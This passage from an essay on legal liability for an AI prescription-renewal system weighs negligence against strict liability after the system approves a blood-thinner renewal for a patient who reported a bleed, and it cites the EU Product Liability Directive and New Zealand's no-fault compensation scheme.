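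If the court judges the company as a developer, Ruth has to show that its engineers were careless, perhaps because they never tested whether the system understood "my stools look like tar". To prove that, she would need to find out why the system ignored her answer, which would probably require an expert with access to the software. That could easily cost more than the $40,000 she is trying to recover, so a company could escape liability because its system was hard to understand. Here the difference between a person and a machine justifies demanding more transparency, unless the law removes the need for it.

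Strict liability removes it. The company pays in the first two cases even if its engineers never discover the cause. The EU has moved partway towards this. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the injured person shows that it is likely.

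None of this would help Ruth much if Doctronic's original terms were valid. She would have paid at most $8 for 90-day renewals over six months, so the cap would limit her recovery to $200. A court might refuse to enforce the cap, but she would have to go to court to find out.

### What payment leaves unexplained

Strict liability for AI would itself be a double standard, since injured patients normally have to prove negligence against a doctor. Extending the rule to doctors would remove the inconsistency. New Zealand comes close to this with a public scheme that compensates people injured by medical treatment whether or not anyone was at fault. But there are also reasons to treat the company differently, since it can spread the cost over all its customers and is much better placed than Ruth to find the fault.

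Strict liability would also give the company a reason to look for the cause. Suppose it issues 100,000 renewals a year and five of them cause injuries like Ruth's. It would owe $200,000 a year, or $2 per renewal, which is half its fee. If its engineers could find and fix the cause for less than that, it would pay them to do so. The job of finding an explanation would then fall to the company, which has the software, rather than to a woman recovering from a bleed.

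This incentive has limits. A company that earns enough from renewals may prefer to pay for a few injuries and leave the fault in place, a small company may run out of money before it has paid everyone, and compensation can't help a patient who has died. Even after Ruth has been paid, the regulator still has to decide whether the system should go on prescribing, and for that it needs to know why the system approved her renewal. If the system ignored her answer because of the word she used for her stools, every patient who uses the same word is at risk, and the state should stop renewals of blood thinners until the company has repaired the fault. If Ruth mistyped her answer, the state may only need to change the form.
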